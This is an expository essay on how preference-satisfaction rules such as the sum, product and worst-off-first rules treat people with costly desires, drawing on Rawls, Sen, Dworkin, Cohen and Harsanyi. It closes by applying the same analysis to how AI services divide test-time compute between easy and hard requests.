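# How preference-satisfaction objectives treat people with costly desires

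## What makes a desire costly, and what the objective adds up

A preference-satisfaction objective is a rule that ranks ways of dividing resources only by how far they satisfy people's preferences. The best-known is the version of utilitarianism that counts satisfied preferences. Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1970s about how such rules treat people whose desires cost a lot to satisfy. One of their standard examples comes from an essay by the political philosopher John Rawls in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Rawls imagined two people, one who is content with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes.

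Suppose a planner has a fixed budget to feed two diners, one content with beans and the other wanting claret. She could give them equal sums, which would leave the second much less satisfied than the first. She could give the second more, until both are equally satisfied, though the first might object to getting less because of someone else's tastes. Or she could spend each pound where it adds the most satisfaction, which means favouring beans over claret. Rawls's view was closest to equal sums, because he held that citizens are responsible for their own ends. The other two options also have serious defenders.

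### Satisfied, or merely pleased

"Satisfied" can mean two things here, which the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989) separates in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*. A preference ranks states of the world and is satisfied if the world is the way the person prefers, whether or not he knows it, while enjoyment is an agreeable state of consciousness. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, draws much the same distinction between theories that define welfare as success in getting what one wants and theories that define it by how one's conscious life goes.

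Satisfying a desire for food usually brings enjoyment, but satisfying other desires may not. Dworkin points out that some people care deeply about the conservation of beauty they will never see. If it survives, their desire is satisfied, though they may feel nothing. An artist who works in constant misery because he could not live with himself otherwise has the life he most values but does not enjoy it. In *The Taste Approach*, the political theorist Tor Otterholt mentions a standard problem for desire theories of well-being, which is that a wish fulfilled without a person's knowledge may not make that person any better off. This is a doubt about what well-being is, and a preference-satisfaction objective counts the fulfilled wish either way.

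Anyone using such an objective must also choose which preferences to count. Dworkin sorts preferences into political ones (about how much other people should get), impersonal ones (about things like the advance of science) and personal ones (about one's own experiences or situation). The debate over costly desires is nearly all about personal preferences, such as those concerning one's own dinner, hobby or wheelchair.

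Satisfaction is also hard to measure. Dworkin describes Jack and Jill, who have the same resources, are both healthy and get about the same enjoyment from their days. Jack thinks any busy, engaged life is full of value, while Jill thinks hardly any life is. If asked how well their lives are going overall, Jack will give a high rating and Jill a low one. Dworkin sees no reason here to move resources from Jack to Jill, and that seems right. But a planner who measures satisfaction by questionnaire may conclude that Jill has costly desires when she is only judging her life by a stricter standard. Dworkin sets such practical difficulties aside because he thinks an ideal can survive a fair number of unclear comparisons. Any calculation about costly desires has to set them aside too, because it makes no sense unless one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's.

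### The cost of a unit of satisfaction

Write *B* for the planner's budget and *x* for the share of it that one person gets. Write *c* for the resources that this person needs for one unit of satisfaction. The person's satisfaction *s* is then

*s* = *x* / *c*

Otterholt uses the same form, with well-being equal to income divided by *c*, the cost of a person's tastes. If *c* is 1 for the bean eater and 2 for the wine drinker, then £6 gives the bean eater 6 units of satisfaction and the wine drinker 3.

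A costly desire is one that takes more resources than other people's desires to satisfy to the same degree, so its *c* is higher than theirs. It may come from a taste, a need, a disability or a craving. Writers differ on how much more it must take. Louis Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, notes that the philosopher Thomas Scanlon has in mind people who cannot reach a normal level of satisfaction without very high spending, while Dworkin includes anyone who needs more income than others do. The wider definition is more useful here, since a *c* of 1.1 raises the same question as a *c* of 50, though it is less pressing.

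Whether a desire is costly depends on how much satisfaction a given amount of money brings, not on the price of the desired good. Kaplow gives the case of one person who likes a good priced at $5 and another who likes a good priced at $10, where each unit of the $10 good gives its buyer twice as much satisfaction. With $10 each, the first buys two units and the second buys one. They end up equally satisfied, so their *c* is identical.

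The straight line in *s* = *x*/*c* is a simplification that leaves out two facts. First, money usually does less for a person the more of it he has. In the illustration from the London Review of Books' *Freer than Others*, an additional hundred pounds means more to someone who has little than to someone who has a lot. Second, some costs come in a lump at the start. Cohen mentions people who need twice the normal ration because half of it goes on offsetting a handicap, for instance by paying for kidney dialysis. Once they have paid for the dialysis, the next pound may do as much for them as for anybody. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1979) points out in *Equality of What?* that a person can be badly off at a given income and still gain as much as others, or more, from a little extra. The formula rules this out, because someone whose *c* is twice as high gets half as much from the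 whole share and half as much from each further pound. Its implications therefore need checking against cases where someone gets less than others from the same share but at least as much from the next pound.

None of this makes any desire costly in itself. In Cohen's example, Paul loves photography and Fred loves fishing. Fred can easily afford to fish, but Paul cannot afford to take pictures. The difference comes from prices rather than from anything in the two men's minds. Prices depend partly on what other people want. Kaplow observes that wide demand for a scarce thing bids up its price, while wide demand for something that can be mass-produced may bring the price down. A man with an odd hobby may therefore face a high *c* only because few others share it. Prices also depend on technology. Cohen was writing in 1989, when every exposure used up film. A digital camera would have greatly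 lowered Paul's *c* without changing his love of photography.

Cohen thinks the typical person with an expensive taste in music regrets that it "happens to be expensive", but doesn't regret the taste itself. Such a person can accept the taste as part of who they are and still deny that its price is their doing.

### Taste, need, disability, craving

Dworkin imagines a wealthy father drawing up his will. One of his five children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one wants a political career that would take a great deal of money, one is a sculptor who works in expensive material, and one is a poet with humble needs. All but the poet have costly desires, but hardly anyone thinks those four have equally good claims to a larger inheritance. Dworkin expects most people to favour the blind child, resist giving the playboy more, and place the politician and the sculptor somewhere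 in between.

An expensive taste is a costly desire that comes from what someone likes or values, not from what they are able to do. Sen's examples are people who must be "deluged in champagne and buried in caviar" to get as much out of life as others get from a sandwich and a beer. The sculptor also has an expensive taste, although her ambition sounds better than a desire for champagne.

People's needs vary with their bodies and surroundings. Sen lists health, longevity, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and even body size, since larger people need more food and cloth. These differences are everywhere, and he objects to treating them as a few hard cases. Cohen adds people who are especially sensitive to cold and must buy heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable as their neighbours.

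People with disabilities need extra resources to do things that others can do without extra resources. Cohen describes a man with paralysed legs who needs an expensive wheelchair to get around. The same man can move his arms better than most people can, but severe pain follows whenever he does, and the medicine that prevents it is expensive. The medicine doesn't compensate for an inability, since he can already move his arms, and it would be perverse to say that he has a taste for painless movement. The medicine is best classed as a need, if it fits any category. Cohen uses the case to argue that egalitarians care about suffering as well as about what people are able to do.

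A craving is a desire that its owner would rather not have because, as Cohen reports Dworkin's description, it interferes with his plans and leaves him frustrated, or even in pain, when it goes unmet. Cohen replies that some people with cravings never reflect enough to wish to be rid of them, and that it seems unfair to refuse them help for that reason. This is a good point, and it means that the line between cravings and other tastes will be imprecise.

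These borders matter to almost everyone who has written on the subject. Rawls set special medical needs aside as a separate and difficult problem, and discussed his two diners on the assumption that everybody's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal range. But a planner who follows a preference-satisfaction objective ignores the borders. If a person's *c* is 2, the planner's ranking is the same whether the cause is blindness or a taste for Burgundy. In a passage that Sen quotes, Rawls complained about how utilitarianism treats people's desires: "we ask no questions about their source or quality". Any reason to treat the blind child and the playboy differently has to come from outside the objective.

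### Three rules for combining satisfactions

The planner still needs a rule for choosing a division based on the two people's satisfactions. Under the sum rule, which is the utilitarian one, she chooses the division with the greatest total satisfaction. Under the product rule, she chooses the division with the greatest product of the two satisfactions, which economists call Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. Under the worst-off-first rule, or maximin, she chooses the division in which the least satisfied person is as satisfied as possible. Sen points out that Rawls, to whom maximin is often attributed, applied it to what he called primary goods, such as liberties, income and wealth, and not to satisfaction.

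Three pairs of numbers that Sen uses bring out how the rules differ. Each pair gives the satisfaction of two people.

| Satisfactions | Sum | Product | Least satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 and 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 and 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The sum rule ranks the first two rows equally, while the other two rules rank 3 and 2 higher. Between the first row and the last, the product rule ranks the last higher, because one person's gain of 7 outweighs the other's loss of 1. The worst-off-first rule, or maximin, still ranks 3 and 2 higher, and would even if the 10 were a million. Sen criticises the sum rule for ignoring how satisfaction is spread between people, and maximin for ignoring how much anyone stands to gain or lose.

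All three rules use only the list of satisfactions. In their introduction, Sen and Williams compare the place of individuals in utilitarianism to that of individual petrol tanks in an analysis of national petrol consumption. Dividing the money equally is a different sort of rule, because the planner can do it without knowing anyone's satisfaction.

Designers of AI systems face the planner's problem too. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the field's dominant practice, which it describes as aiming to satisfy human preferences, or people's aggregate preferences when a system serves many of them. A system with many users has to divide something scarce among them, at least the computing effort that goes into each answer, and some users' requests take far more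 of it than others' to satisfy to the same degree. In the notation above, those users have a high *c*.

### A smaller share and lower satisfaction

A person with a costly desire may get fewer resources than others, or may end up less satisfied than others, whatever their share of resources. People often conflate the two as being "worse off", and much of the disagreement about costly desires is about which one a writer objects to.

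In the earlier example of the diners, suppose *c* is 1 for the bean eater and 2 for the wine drinker, and the planner has £12 to divide. If she splits it evenly, each gets £6, and their satisfactions are 6 and 3, so the wine drinker is less satisfied even though their shares are equal. If she gives the bean eater £4 and the wine drinker £8, both reach a satisfaction of 4, but the bean eater has a smaller share.

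She might also give the bean eater £8 and the wine drinker £4. Their satisfactions are then 8 and 2, so the wine drinker has both less money and less satisfaction. Sen describes a case with this structure in which the high *c* comes from a disability rather than expensive tastes. A disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as someone who is very good at turning income into pleasure. The utilitarian planner also gives the disabled person less income, which leaves them what Sen calls "doubly worse off".

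## How adding up satisfaction shifts resources away from costly desires

In Sen's case, the planner gives the disabled person less money because each pound would add more to total satisfaction if it went to someone else. The same reasoning applies to any costly desire. A short calculation shows the size of the effect, which depends mostly on how much extra weight the planner gives to less satisfied people.

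### The share formula

Suppose the wine drinker's tastes have become more expensive, so that his *c* is 4 while the bean eater's is still 1, and the planner has £100 to divide. For each person she works out

*s*^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

and she picks the division for which the two results add up to the most. The number ρ is her inequality aversion. If ρ is 0, the expression is simply *s*, and she is following the sum rule. If ρ is 1, the expression would mean dividing by zero, so she uses the logarithm of *s* instead. Adding logarithms ranks divisions in the same order as multiplying satisfactions, which makes this the product rule. As ρ grows without limit, her choice approaches that of the worst-off-first rule.

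*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) interprets ρ as a rate of exchange between people. Suppose one person's satisfaction is 20 and another's is 5. For small changes, each unit the second person gains makes up for a loss of (20/5)^ρ units to the first. That is 1 unit at ρ = 0, 4 units at ρ = 1 and 16 units at ρ = 2. The paper concedes that it is not obvious which rate suits a given application. Engineers call this family of rules alpha fairness, and *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) notes that the version with ρ = 1 is widely used in telecommunications. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) adapts the family into a training objective for groups of AI agents.

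To find the best division, consider what one more pound does. It raises a person's satisfaction by 1/*c*, and each extra unit of satisfaction adds *s*^(−ρ) to the planner's total. So a pound adds (1/*c*) × (*x*/*c*)^(−ρ). If it added more in one person's hands than in the other's, she could do better by moving it. At the best division, therefore, the last pound adds the same amount for both people. Solving for *x* shows that each person's share is proportional to

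*c*^((ρ−1)/ρ)

and dividing by *c* shows that each person's satisfaction is proportional to *c*^(−1/ρ). Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, derive an equivalent formula for dividing a budget according to predicted benefits. At ρ = 0 the exponents make no sense, and the answer is simply that all the money goes to whoever has the lowest *c*.

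| ρ | Bean eater's share (*c* = 1) | Wine drinker's share (*c* = 4) | Their satisfactions | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum rule) | £100 | £0 | 100 and 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | £80 | £20 | 80 and 5 | 85 |
| 1 (product rule) | £50 | £50 | 50 and 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 2 | £33 | £67 | 33 and 17 | 50 |
| Very large (worst-off-first) | £20 | £80 | 20 and 20 | 40 |

An equal split shows why ρ = 1 is the turning point. With £50 each, the wine drinker has a quarter of the bean eater's satisfaction, so each unit he gains counts for 4^ρ times as much, but a pound buys him only a quarter as many units. At ρ = 1 the two effects cancel, and the planner has no reason to move money either way (a market where everyone starts with the same money gives the same result). The wine drinker gets less than half the money when ρ is below 1, because the higher cost of satisfying him outweighs the extra weight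 on his gains, and more than half when ρ is above 1, because the extra weight is then the larger effect.

The wine drinker is less satisfied than the bean eater at every value of ρ short of the limit. So someone who objects only to his smaller share has no complaint once ρ reaches 1, but someone who objects to his lower satisfaction has one until the limit. Meeting the second complaint in full means moving from the top row of the table to the bottom one, which takes 80 units of satisfaction from the bean eater and gives the wine drinker 20.

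The sum rule also responds far more abruptly to differences in cost than similar rules do. If the wine drinker's *c* were 1.1 instead of 4, the sum rule would still give him nothing, whereas a planner with ρ at 0.5 would give him about £48 of the £100.

### When satisfaction itself levels off

That abruptness comes from assuming that the hundredth pound's worth of beans pleases as much as the first. If satisfaction has diminishing returns, the plain sum rule can produce the divisions in the table's lower rows. For example, if a person's satisfaction is the square root of *x*/*c*, maximising the sum gives the same division as ρ = 0.5, which is £80 and £20. Here, though, ρ describes how quickly people's satisfaction levels off rather than the planner's concern for the less satisfied.

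If satisfaction rises with log(*x*/*c*), the sum rule yields equal shares. Since log(*x*/*c*) equals log *x* minus log *c*, a high *c* lowers a person's satisfaction by a fixed amount but doesn't change how much the next pound adds. If returns diminish faster than that, the sum rule gives the wine drinker a larger share. A utilitarian can therefore deny that adding up satisfaction always disadvantages people with costly desires.

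The result depends on assumptions about satisfaction that may not hold for real desires, though. Everyone must have the same satisfaction curve, except that a person with a *c* of 4 needs exactly four times the money to reach any given point on it. Doubling someone's money must also always cut the satisfaction they get from the next pound by the same factor (by half, in the logarithmic case).

The kidney patient in Cohen's discussion has a different kind of cost, a lump sum that must be paid before he gets any satisfaction. Suppose that his dialysis costs £20, and that each person's satisfaction is otherwise the square root of the money they have left after medical bills. With £100 to divide between the patient and a healthy person, a utilitarian planner gives the patient £60 and the other person £40. Both then have £40 to live on and are equally satisfied, so the patient is fully compensated.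 If dialysis costs £60, paying for it leaves each person £20 and produces a total satisfaction of about 8.9, while giving all £100 to the healthy person produces 10. The planner therefore gives the patient nothing. Under the same rule, the patient is fully compensated if dialysis costs less than £50 and gets nothing if it costs more.

### All-or-nothing desires

Some desires, such as the desire for an operation, can't be partly satisfied. Suppose five people each want one such thing, the things cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the planner has a budget of 10. If she counts each satisfied desire as one and maximizes the total, she spends the whole budget on the four cheapest and the fifth person gets nothing. She could satisfy the fifth person only by turning away the other four.

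A somewhat larger budget doesn't help him. With 15, the planner can satisfy the fifth person and at most two others, so she still chooses the four cheap desires and leaves 5 unspent. At 16, she can replace the person whose desire costs 4 with the person whose desire costs 10, but the two options tie because each satisfies four people. Only a budget of 20, which is enough for everybody, guarantees that his desire is satisfied.

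Raising ρ does little here either. If an unsatisfied desire scores zero, every affordable choice leaves someone at zero. The product of the satisfactions and the satisfaction of the worst-off person are then always zero, so neither the product rule nor the worst-off-first rule can rank the choices. Sen describes a common way of breaking such ties, called leximin, in which the planner compares the worst-off people, then the second worst-off, and so on. With a budget of 10, leximin also favours the four over the one. To give the fifth person a chance, the planner would have to leave this family of rules, for instance by tossing a coin between him and the other four, which would satisfy 2.5 people on average instead of 4.

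In *A New Book, The Structure of Fair Solutions, Reshapes Optimization*, Miller gives the example of a model that might overlook patients with rare conditions because it maximizes the life-years saved by organ transplants. Health services rank treatments on the same principle when they try to buy the most quality-adjusted life years for their money.

### Intensity and the utility monster

So far each satisfied desire has counted equally. If the fifth person wanted his thing more than four times as much as each of the others wanted theirs, a planner following the sum rule would satisfy him alone. The sum rule favors desires that yield the most satisfaction per unit of cost. Wang and Chen use one number for what a unit of the resource costs and another for how much a person benefits from it. The *c* in the share formula is the cost divided by the benefit, so a desire for an expensive thing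 may have a low *c* if the person wants it badly enough.

The result therefore depends on how the planner compares different people's satisfaction. If she decides that the wine drinker gets twice as much satisfaction from each pound as she had thought, his *c* falls from 4 to 2. At ρ = 0.5 his share rises from £20 to £33, because money spent on him now seems to produce more satisfaction. At ρ = 1, the product rule, it stays at £50. Under the worst-off-first rule it falls from £80 to £67, because he now seems easier to please. People who want a larger share thus have a reason to exaggerate how much they enjoy things under rules near the sum rule, and how hard they are to please under rules near the worst-off-first rule. Under the product rule, neither exaggeration would increase their share.

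The planner can also make honest mistakes. Wang and Chen discuss a predictive model that underestimates how much a disadvantaged group would benefit from some resource. A planner who relied on it to equalize benefits could give that group more than its true benefits justify, while one who relied on it to maximize total benefit would give the group too little. In Wang and Chen's own test, which divides a healthcare resource among patients, the benefit score gives equal weight to a measure of chronic illness and a measure of the costs that care could avoid. That weighting is a choice, and with other weights some patients would appear to need more of the resource to get the same benefit.

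The best-known objection about intensity comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined a utility monster, a being that gains enormously more from any sacrifice people make for it than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to require them to give it everything. In the share formula, the monster has a tiny *c*, say 0.01. If it lives among a hundred ordinary people whose *c* is 1, it gets the whole budget under the sum rule and half at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1 it gets the same as anybody else, and at ρ = 2 it gets a tenth of what each of the others gets. Nozick's case reverses the usual one, because everybody else, including the bean eater, has costly desires compared with the monster.

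One possible reply is that a preference-satisfaction objective cannot identify anyone as a utility monster, because preferences have no natural unit. If a person is indifferent between beans for certain and an even chance of claret or nothing, then beans lie halfway between nothing and claret on his scale. But his choices fit a scale from 0 to 1 just as well as a scale from 0 to 1,000, so they cannot show that he wants claret more than somebody else does. This reply is correct, but without some way of comparing people, the planner also cannot say that anybody's desires are costly.

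She could instead rescale everyone's preferences so that each person's worst outcome scores 0 and best outcome scores 1. This solves the problem of the monster, since no one can add more than 1 to the total, but it doesn't help the five people with all-or-nothing desires, who were already on such a scale. Rescaling also makes someone who slightly prefers a blue cup to a green one count as much as someone who wants relief from severe pain. And if two diners enjoy beans equally but one can also imagine a magnificent banquet, beans will score lower on his scale, and he will seem to need more resources to satisfy because of a meal he never gets. The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, agreed with Rawls that this method depends on arbitrary and implausible moral assumptions.

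The planner could instead scale people's utilities by how much she thinks their gains matter morally. If she thinks a pound matters more when it goes to a disabled person, she records a higher utility for it and then adds up as before. She makes all the moral decisions when she chooses the scales, and the total only reflects them. Sen remarks that this version of utilitarianism meets little resistance "mainly because it says so little".

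Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, propose a way to judge policies without comparing how intensely people want things. For each person they find the payment that would exactly cancel the effect of a change in prices, then take the median of these payments instead of the usual average. One person's enormous gain cannot shift the median, so the test is not vulnerable to utility monsters. But it also doesn't protect the fifth person in the all-or-nothing case, because a policy that benefits three people in five passes however badly it treats the other two.

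### Sen's objection to the sum rule

Sen's case of the disabled person assumes that satisfaction can be compared between people as a matter of fact, independently of anyone's moral views. Suppose the other person's satisfaction is the square root of their income, and the disabled person gets half as much satisfaction from the same income. If they split £100 equally, their satisfactions are about 7.1 and 3.5. Maximizing total satisfaction changes the split to £80 and £20, which raises the other person's satisfaction to about 8.9 and lowers the disabled person's to about 2.2, from half of the other's to a quarter.

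The obvious utilitarian reply is that returns diminish, so people who are badly off usually gain more from an extra pound. Sen accepts that this can happen, and that the sum rule then favours the disabled person. The £20 dialysis case was an example. But he argues that it isn't guaranteed. Someone who gets half as much satisfaction from every income also gets half as much from every additional pound, however quickly returns diminish. In Sen's case, diminishing returns mean that the disabled person gets £20 rather than nothing, but they cannot raise this to an equal share.

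Utilitarians also appeal to diminishing returns to explain why their view generally favours equality. If everybody had the same satisfaction curve, maximising total satisfaction would lead to equal incomes and equal satisfaction. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the planner aims only at the total and would drop equality as soon as people differed, as they do in how easily they are pleased. He adds that his objection doesn't require disadvantage to override everything else. A planner who gave weight both to how badly off people are and to how much they would gain would no longer be a utilitarian.

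That last point makes Sen's claim quite modest, because he only has to show that ρ = 0 is too low. I think few readers will want to defend the move from £50 to £20.

### Greater total benefit

Harsanyi defends the sum rule with cases in which helping the worse-off person does very little good. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would live several months longer with the drug. Harsanyi says that under the worst-off-first rule the doctor would treat the cancer patient, because he is less fortunate, while under both utilitarianism and common sense the doctor would treat the otherwise healthy one.

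The example is weaker than it looks because it depends on how the doctor measures satisfaction. If the measure is the life each patient has left, whoever goes without the drug ends up with nothing. The worst-off person then does equally badly either way, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of the healthy patient, who gains more. Harsanyi's verdict follows only if satisfaction is measured differently, for example by the quality of people's lives as a whole. On that measure, the cancer makes the second patient worse off whatever the doctor does.

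His other main case avoids this problem. A society has some surplus resources that it cannot split. It can use them either to teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional ability and a consuming interest in the subject, or to train someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces and would get some minor satisfaction from it. The worst-off-first rule requires the training, but Harsanyi thinks the teaching would do "much more good". In a separate example, the rule also requires an extremely expensive treatment that would very slightly improve the condition of someone with a similar disability, even though society could afford it only by denying some of its most brilliant members a higher education.

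This is a strong objection to the worst-off-first rule, but it does not establish the sum rule, because many rules lie between the two. Suppose the teaching would raise the mathematician's satisfaction from 10 to 20 and the training would raise the other person's from 1 to 1.1. Under the product rule (ρ = 1), the planner chooses the teaching, because doubling one person's satisfaction outweighs a 10 per cent rise in another's. At ρ = 2, the planner chooses the training. Someone who agrees with Harsanyi about the mathematician and with Sen about the disabled person can hold both views by choosing a ρ of about 1, because the disadvantaged person would gain almost nothing in Harsanyi's case but half as much as the other person in Sen's.

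Rawls also objected that denying someone resources because others would gain more treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replies that using a person as a means is using his body or abilities for other people's purposes, whereas the person who goes without the training has only failed to get resources to which he had no prior right. Harsanyi also argues that the objection would apply equally to a planner who sacrificed the mathematician's important interest to someone else's trivial one. Both replies seem right, but they don't answer Sen's objection, because Sen objects to how satisfaction is distributed and does not claim that anyone has been used.

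### Harsanyi's choice behind the veil

Harsanyi asks which rule a person would choose without knowing who they were going to be. The person has an equal chance of taking each place in society, along with the tastes of whoever holds it. Harsanyi argues that a rational chooser picks whatever gives the highest expected utility. With equal chances, that is the arrangement with the highest average utility, which also has the highest total utility if the number of people is fixed.

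In the example of the two diners, someone with an even chance of being either can expect a satisfaction of 50 if the bean eater gets all the money, about 31 if they get equal shares, and 20 if the planner equalizes satisfaction. Harsanyi's chooser has considered what it would be like to want claret, and still gives the bean eater all the money, knowing there is an even chance of being the wine drinker and getting nothing. If the argument works, the wine drinker can hardly call this unfair, since he would have agreed to it himself.

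Many people would refuse that gamble. Harsanyi answers that the utilities must then be wrong. He measures utility by people's choices between gambles, following the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. If someone will pay $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, then $1,000 has at least a thousand times as much utility for them as $5. By the same method, the utility of someone who dreads ending up with nothing levels off as money increases. If it follows the square root of *x*/*c*, the chooser behind the veil picks £80 and £20. The argument therefore supports adding up satisfaction, but it supports the harshest division only for people who don't mind large risks with their money.

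Rawls objected that choices between gambles reveal attitudes to risk, which have no moral importance. Harsanyi replied that these choices reveal how much people care about the things at stake. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe a related technical objection from Sen and others, who deny that Harsanyi's result is really utilitarian because numbers that fit a person's gambles need not measure how well off that person is. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi. They show that if a classical utilitarian also ranks gambles rationally and respects everyone's preferences between them, the utilities in the utilitarian's sum must be ones that fit people's gambles. This defence works only for those who accept both conditions. A timid person and a bold one might want the same dinner equally and still have different utility curves, and it would be odd if that difference gave one of them a larger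 share.

Rawls and Harsanyi also disagree about probabilities. Rawls holds that people behind the veil have no evidence for assigning any, and should guard against the worst outcome. Harsanyi compares this to turning down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash. He says that looking only at the worst outcome means acting as if it were nearly certain. This seems right about everyday choices. He also argues that if people had really made such an agreement, everyone except the worst-off person could complain that their ancestors had given that person too much priority. But a descendant left with nothing under the sum rule could similarly complain that an ancestor had gambled with his share.

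Harsanyi's method also requires the chooser to compare satisfactions between people by imagining having another person's circumstances and tastes together. For instance, the chooser must judge whether a diet rich in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory by how much the students like fish. Harsanyi thinks such comparisons have a definite meaning because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so anyone with another person's biology and life history would have that person's tastes. He admits that the comparisons are often mistaken in practice. More fundamentally, Sen finds it unclear what people would choose under imaginary ignorance, and he questions whether prudent choice in that situation is a good basis for moral judgments in real life.

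Harsanyi's second argument, from 1955, doesn't rely on a veil of ignorance. Suppose each individual ranks gambles rationally, society does too, and society prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. A coin toss shows why this conflicts with inequality aversion. If heads gives one person 2 units and the other none, and tails does the reverse, each expects 1 unit and is indifferent between the toss and 1 unit for certain. Harsanyi concludes that society should be indifferent too. A planner with ρ above 0 prefers to give each person 1 unit for certain, because the toss will leave somebody with nothing however it lands. Utilitarians and their critics differ here mainly over whether that is a good reason when neither person minds the gamble.

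Even if the utilitarians are right about the coin, the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's satisfaction gets. If the planner counted each unit of the wine drinker's satisfaction four times, that would cancel his *c* of 4, and the planner would have no reason to prefer beans to claret. If the planner counted each unit five times, the wine drinker would get all the money. Harsanyi gets equal weights from a separate premise, that one has an equal chance of being anyone, which he also describes as a moral principle of giving everyone's interests the same weight.

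## How AI systems ration computing effort among easy and hard requests

A language model can put more computing effort into an answer, for instance by reasoning at greater length or trying a problem several times. Researchers call this effort test-time compute. An AI service operator who has a limited amount of it and aims to answer as many requests as possible is following the sum rule, with each answered request counting as one unit of satisfaction.

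### Sharing out attempts

Suppose two requests share a fixed number of attempts, and a request counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. Each attempt succeeds half the time on the easy request and 2 per cent of the time on the hard one. The easy request therefore takes two attempts to solve on average and the hard one takes 50, so the hard request's *c* is 25 times as high.

An extra attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then after *k* attempts the next one adds

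*p*(1 − *p*)^*k*

to the expected number of solved requests. The first attempt at the easy request adds 0.5, and the next four add 0.25, 0.125, 0.063 and 0.031. The first attempt at the hard request adds 0.02. An operator who wants as many solved requests as possible therefore makes five attempts at the easy request before making any at the hard one. A sixth attempt at the easy request would add only 0.016, so the next 13 attempts all go to the hard one.

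| Total attempts | Easy request gets | Hard request gets | Chance easy is solved | Chance hard is solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 97% | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 97% | 10% |
| 18 | 5 | 13 | 97% | 23% |
| 100 | 8 | 92 | 99.6% | 84% |

The hard request gets the smaller share of the attempts when there are fewer than ten and the larger share when there are more than ten, but at every budget in the table it is less likely to be solved than the easy one. The shares reverse because nobody gains from solving a request twice, so once the easy request is almost certain to be solved, the operator does best to use the remaining attempts on the hard one. The share formula has no such reversal, because its planner divides a budget of any size in the same proportions.

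### When to give up on a request

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, works out the best division among any number of requests. Write *r* for −ln(1 − *p*), which is close to *p* when *p* is small, and λ for roughly what the last affordable attempt adds. The best number of attempts is then

ln(*r*/λ) / *r*

or none at all if *r* is no greater than λ. If λ is 0.02, for example, a request with a *p* of 50 per cent gets about 5 attempts, one with a *p* of 5 per cent gets about 18, and one with a *p* below 2 per cent gets none. The most attempts go to requests of middling difficulty. A bigger budget lowers λ, so fewer requests count as hopeless and the peak moves towards harder ones. Bae doesn't present the formula as new, since search theorists had a closely related one in the 1950s.

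Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing a language model's effort unevenly and found at least 13 whose methods give the hardest requests the most attempts, with no reduction for requests that are unlikely to be solved. Most of the other papers describe methods that divide something else, such as reasoning length. In a looser first count, 46 papers described methods that divided repeated attempts and specified which requests got more, and 32 of those methods favored harder requests. Language models did much of the sorting of papers, so Bae treats 13 as an approximate lower bound.

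The best of these rules gives each request enough attempts to reach a target chance of success, up to a cap. With a target of 95 per cent and no cap, the easy request above would get 5 attempts and the hard one 149. Like the worst-off-first rule, this in effect equalizes satisfaction. Bae tested the rule on stored answers from open models, with an average of 16 attempts per problem and at least one for each. The rule used the true success rates. The last column of the table shows its gain over an equal split as a share of the largest gain possible.

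| Problems and model | Average success per attempt | Possible gain in problems solved (percentage points) | Share of gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% |
| Programming contests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 | 2% |
| Competition maths, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% |
| Competition maths, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% |
| Competition maths, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% |
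| School maths, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% |

A rule that favours hard problems splits attempts almost equally when nearly every problem is hard. A cruder rule with three fixed tiers did worse than an equal split on most of the hard sets, because it moved attempts towards problems the model could not solve. Bae does not say that the 13 papers are mistaken. Many of their easier tests had budgets large enough that favouring hard requests was close to the best policy, as in the bottom row of the earlier table.

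Whether giving up on a request is unfair to the person who sent it depends partly on whether the model could have solved it. If the model would have failed anyway, the person gets a smaller share of computing effort but is no less satisfied. The people who lose are those whose requests the model could have solved with more attempts, and those whose requests the operator wrongly judges to be hopeless.

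### What the operator knows

The second kind of loss depends on what the operator knows. Suppose that a program can check each answer, as unit tests do for code, so that a request leaves the pool once it is solved. If the operator knows nothing that distinguishes the requests, the best policy is to try each unsolved one in turn (round-robin). Hard requests do fairly well under this policy, because the easy ones soon drop out and leave them the rest of the budget. Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, use a scheme of this sort. In its simplest version, the system makes a few attempts at every open problem in each round and drops a problem once an answer scores high enough. Their algorithms raised performance on one set of competition maths problems by up to 11 percentage points compared with dividing compute equally among the problems. They also report that, when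 some of the hard problems are unsolvable, the algorithms learn to favour the solvable ones.

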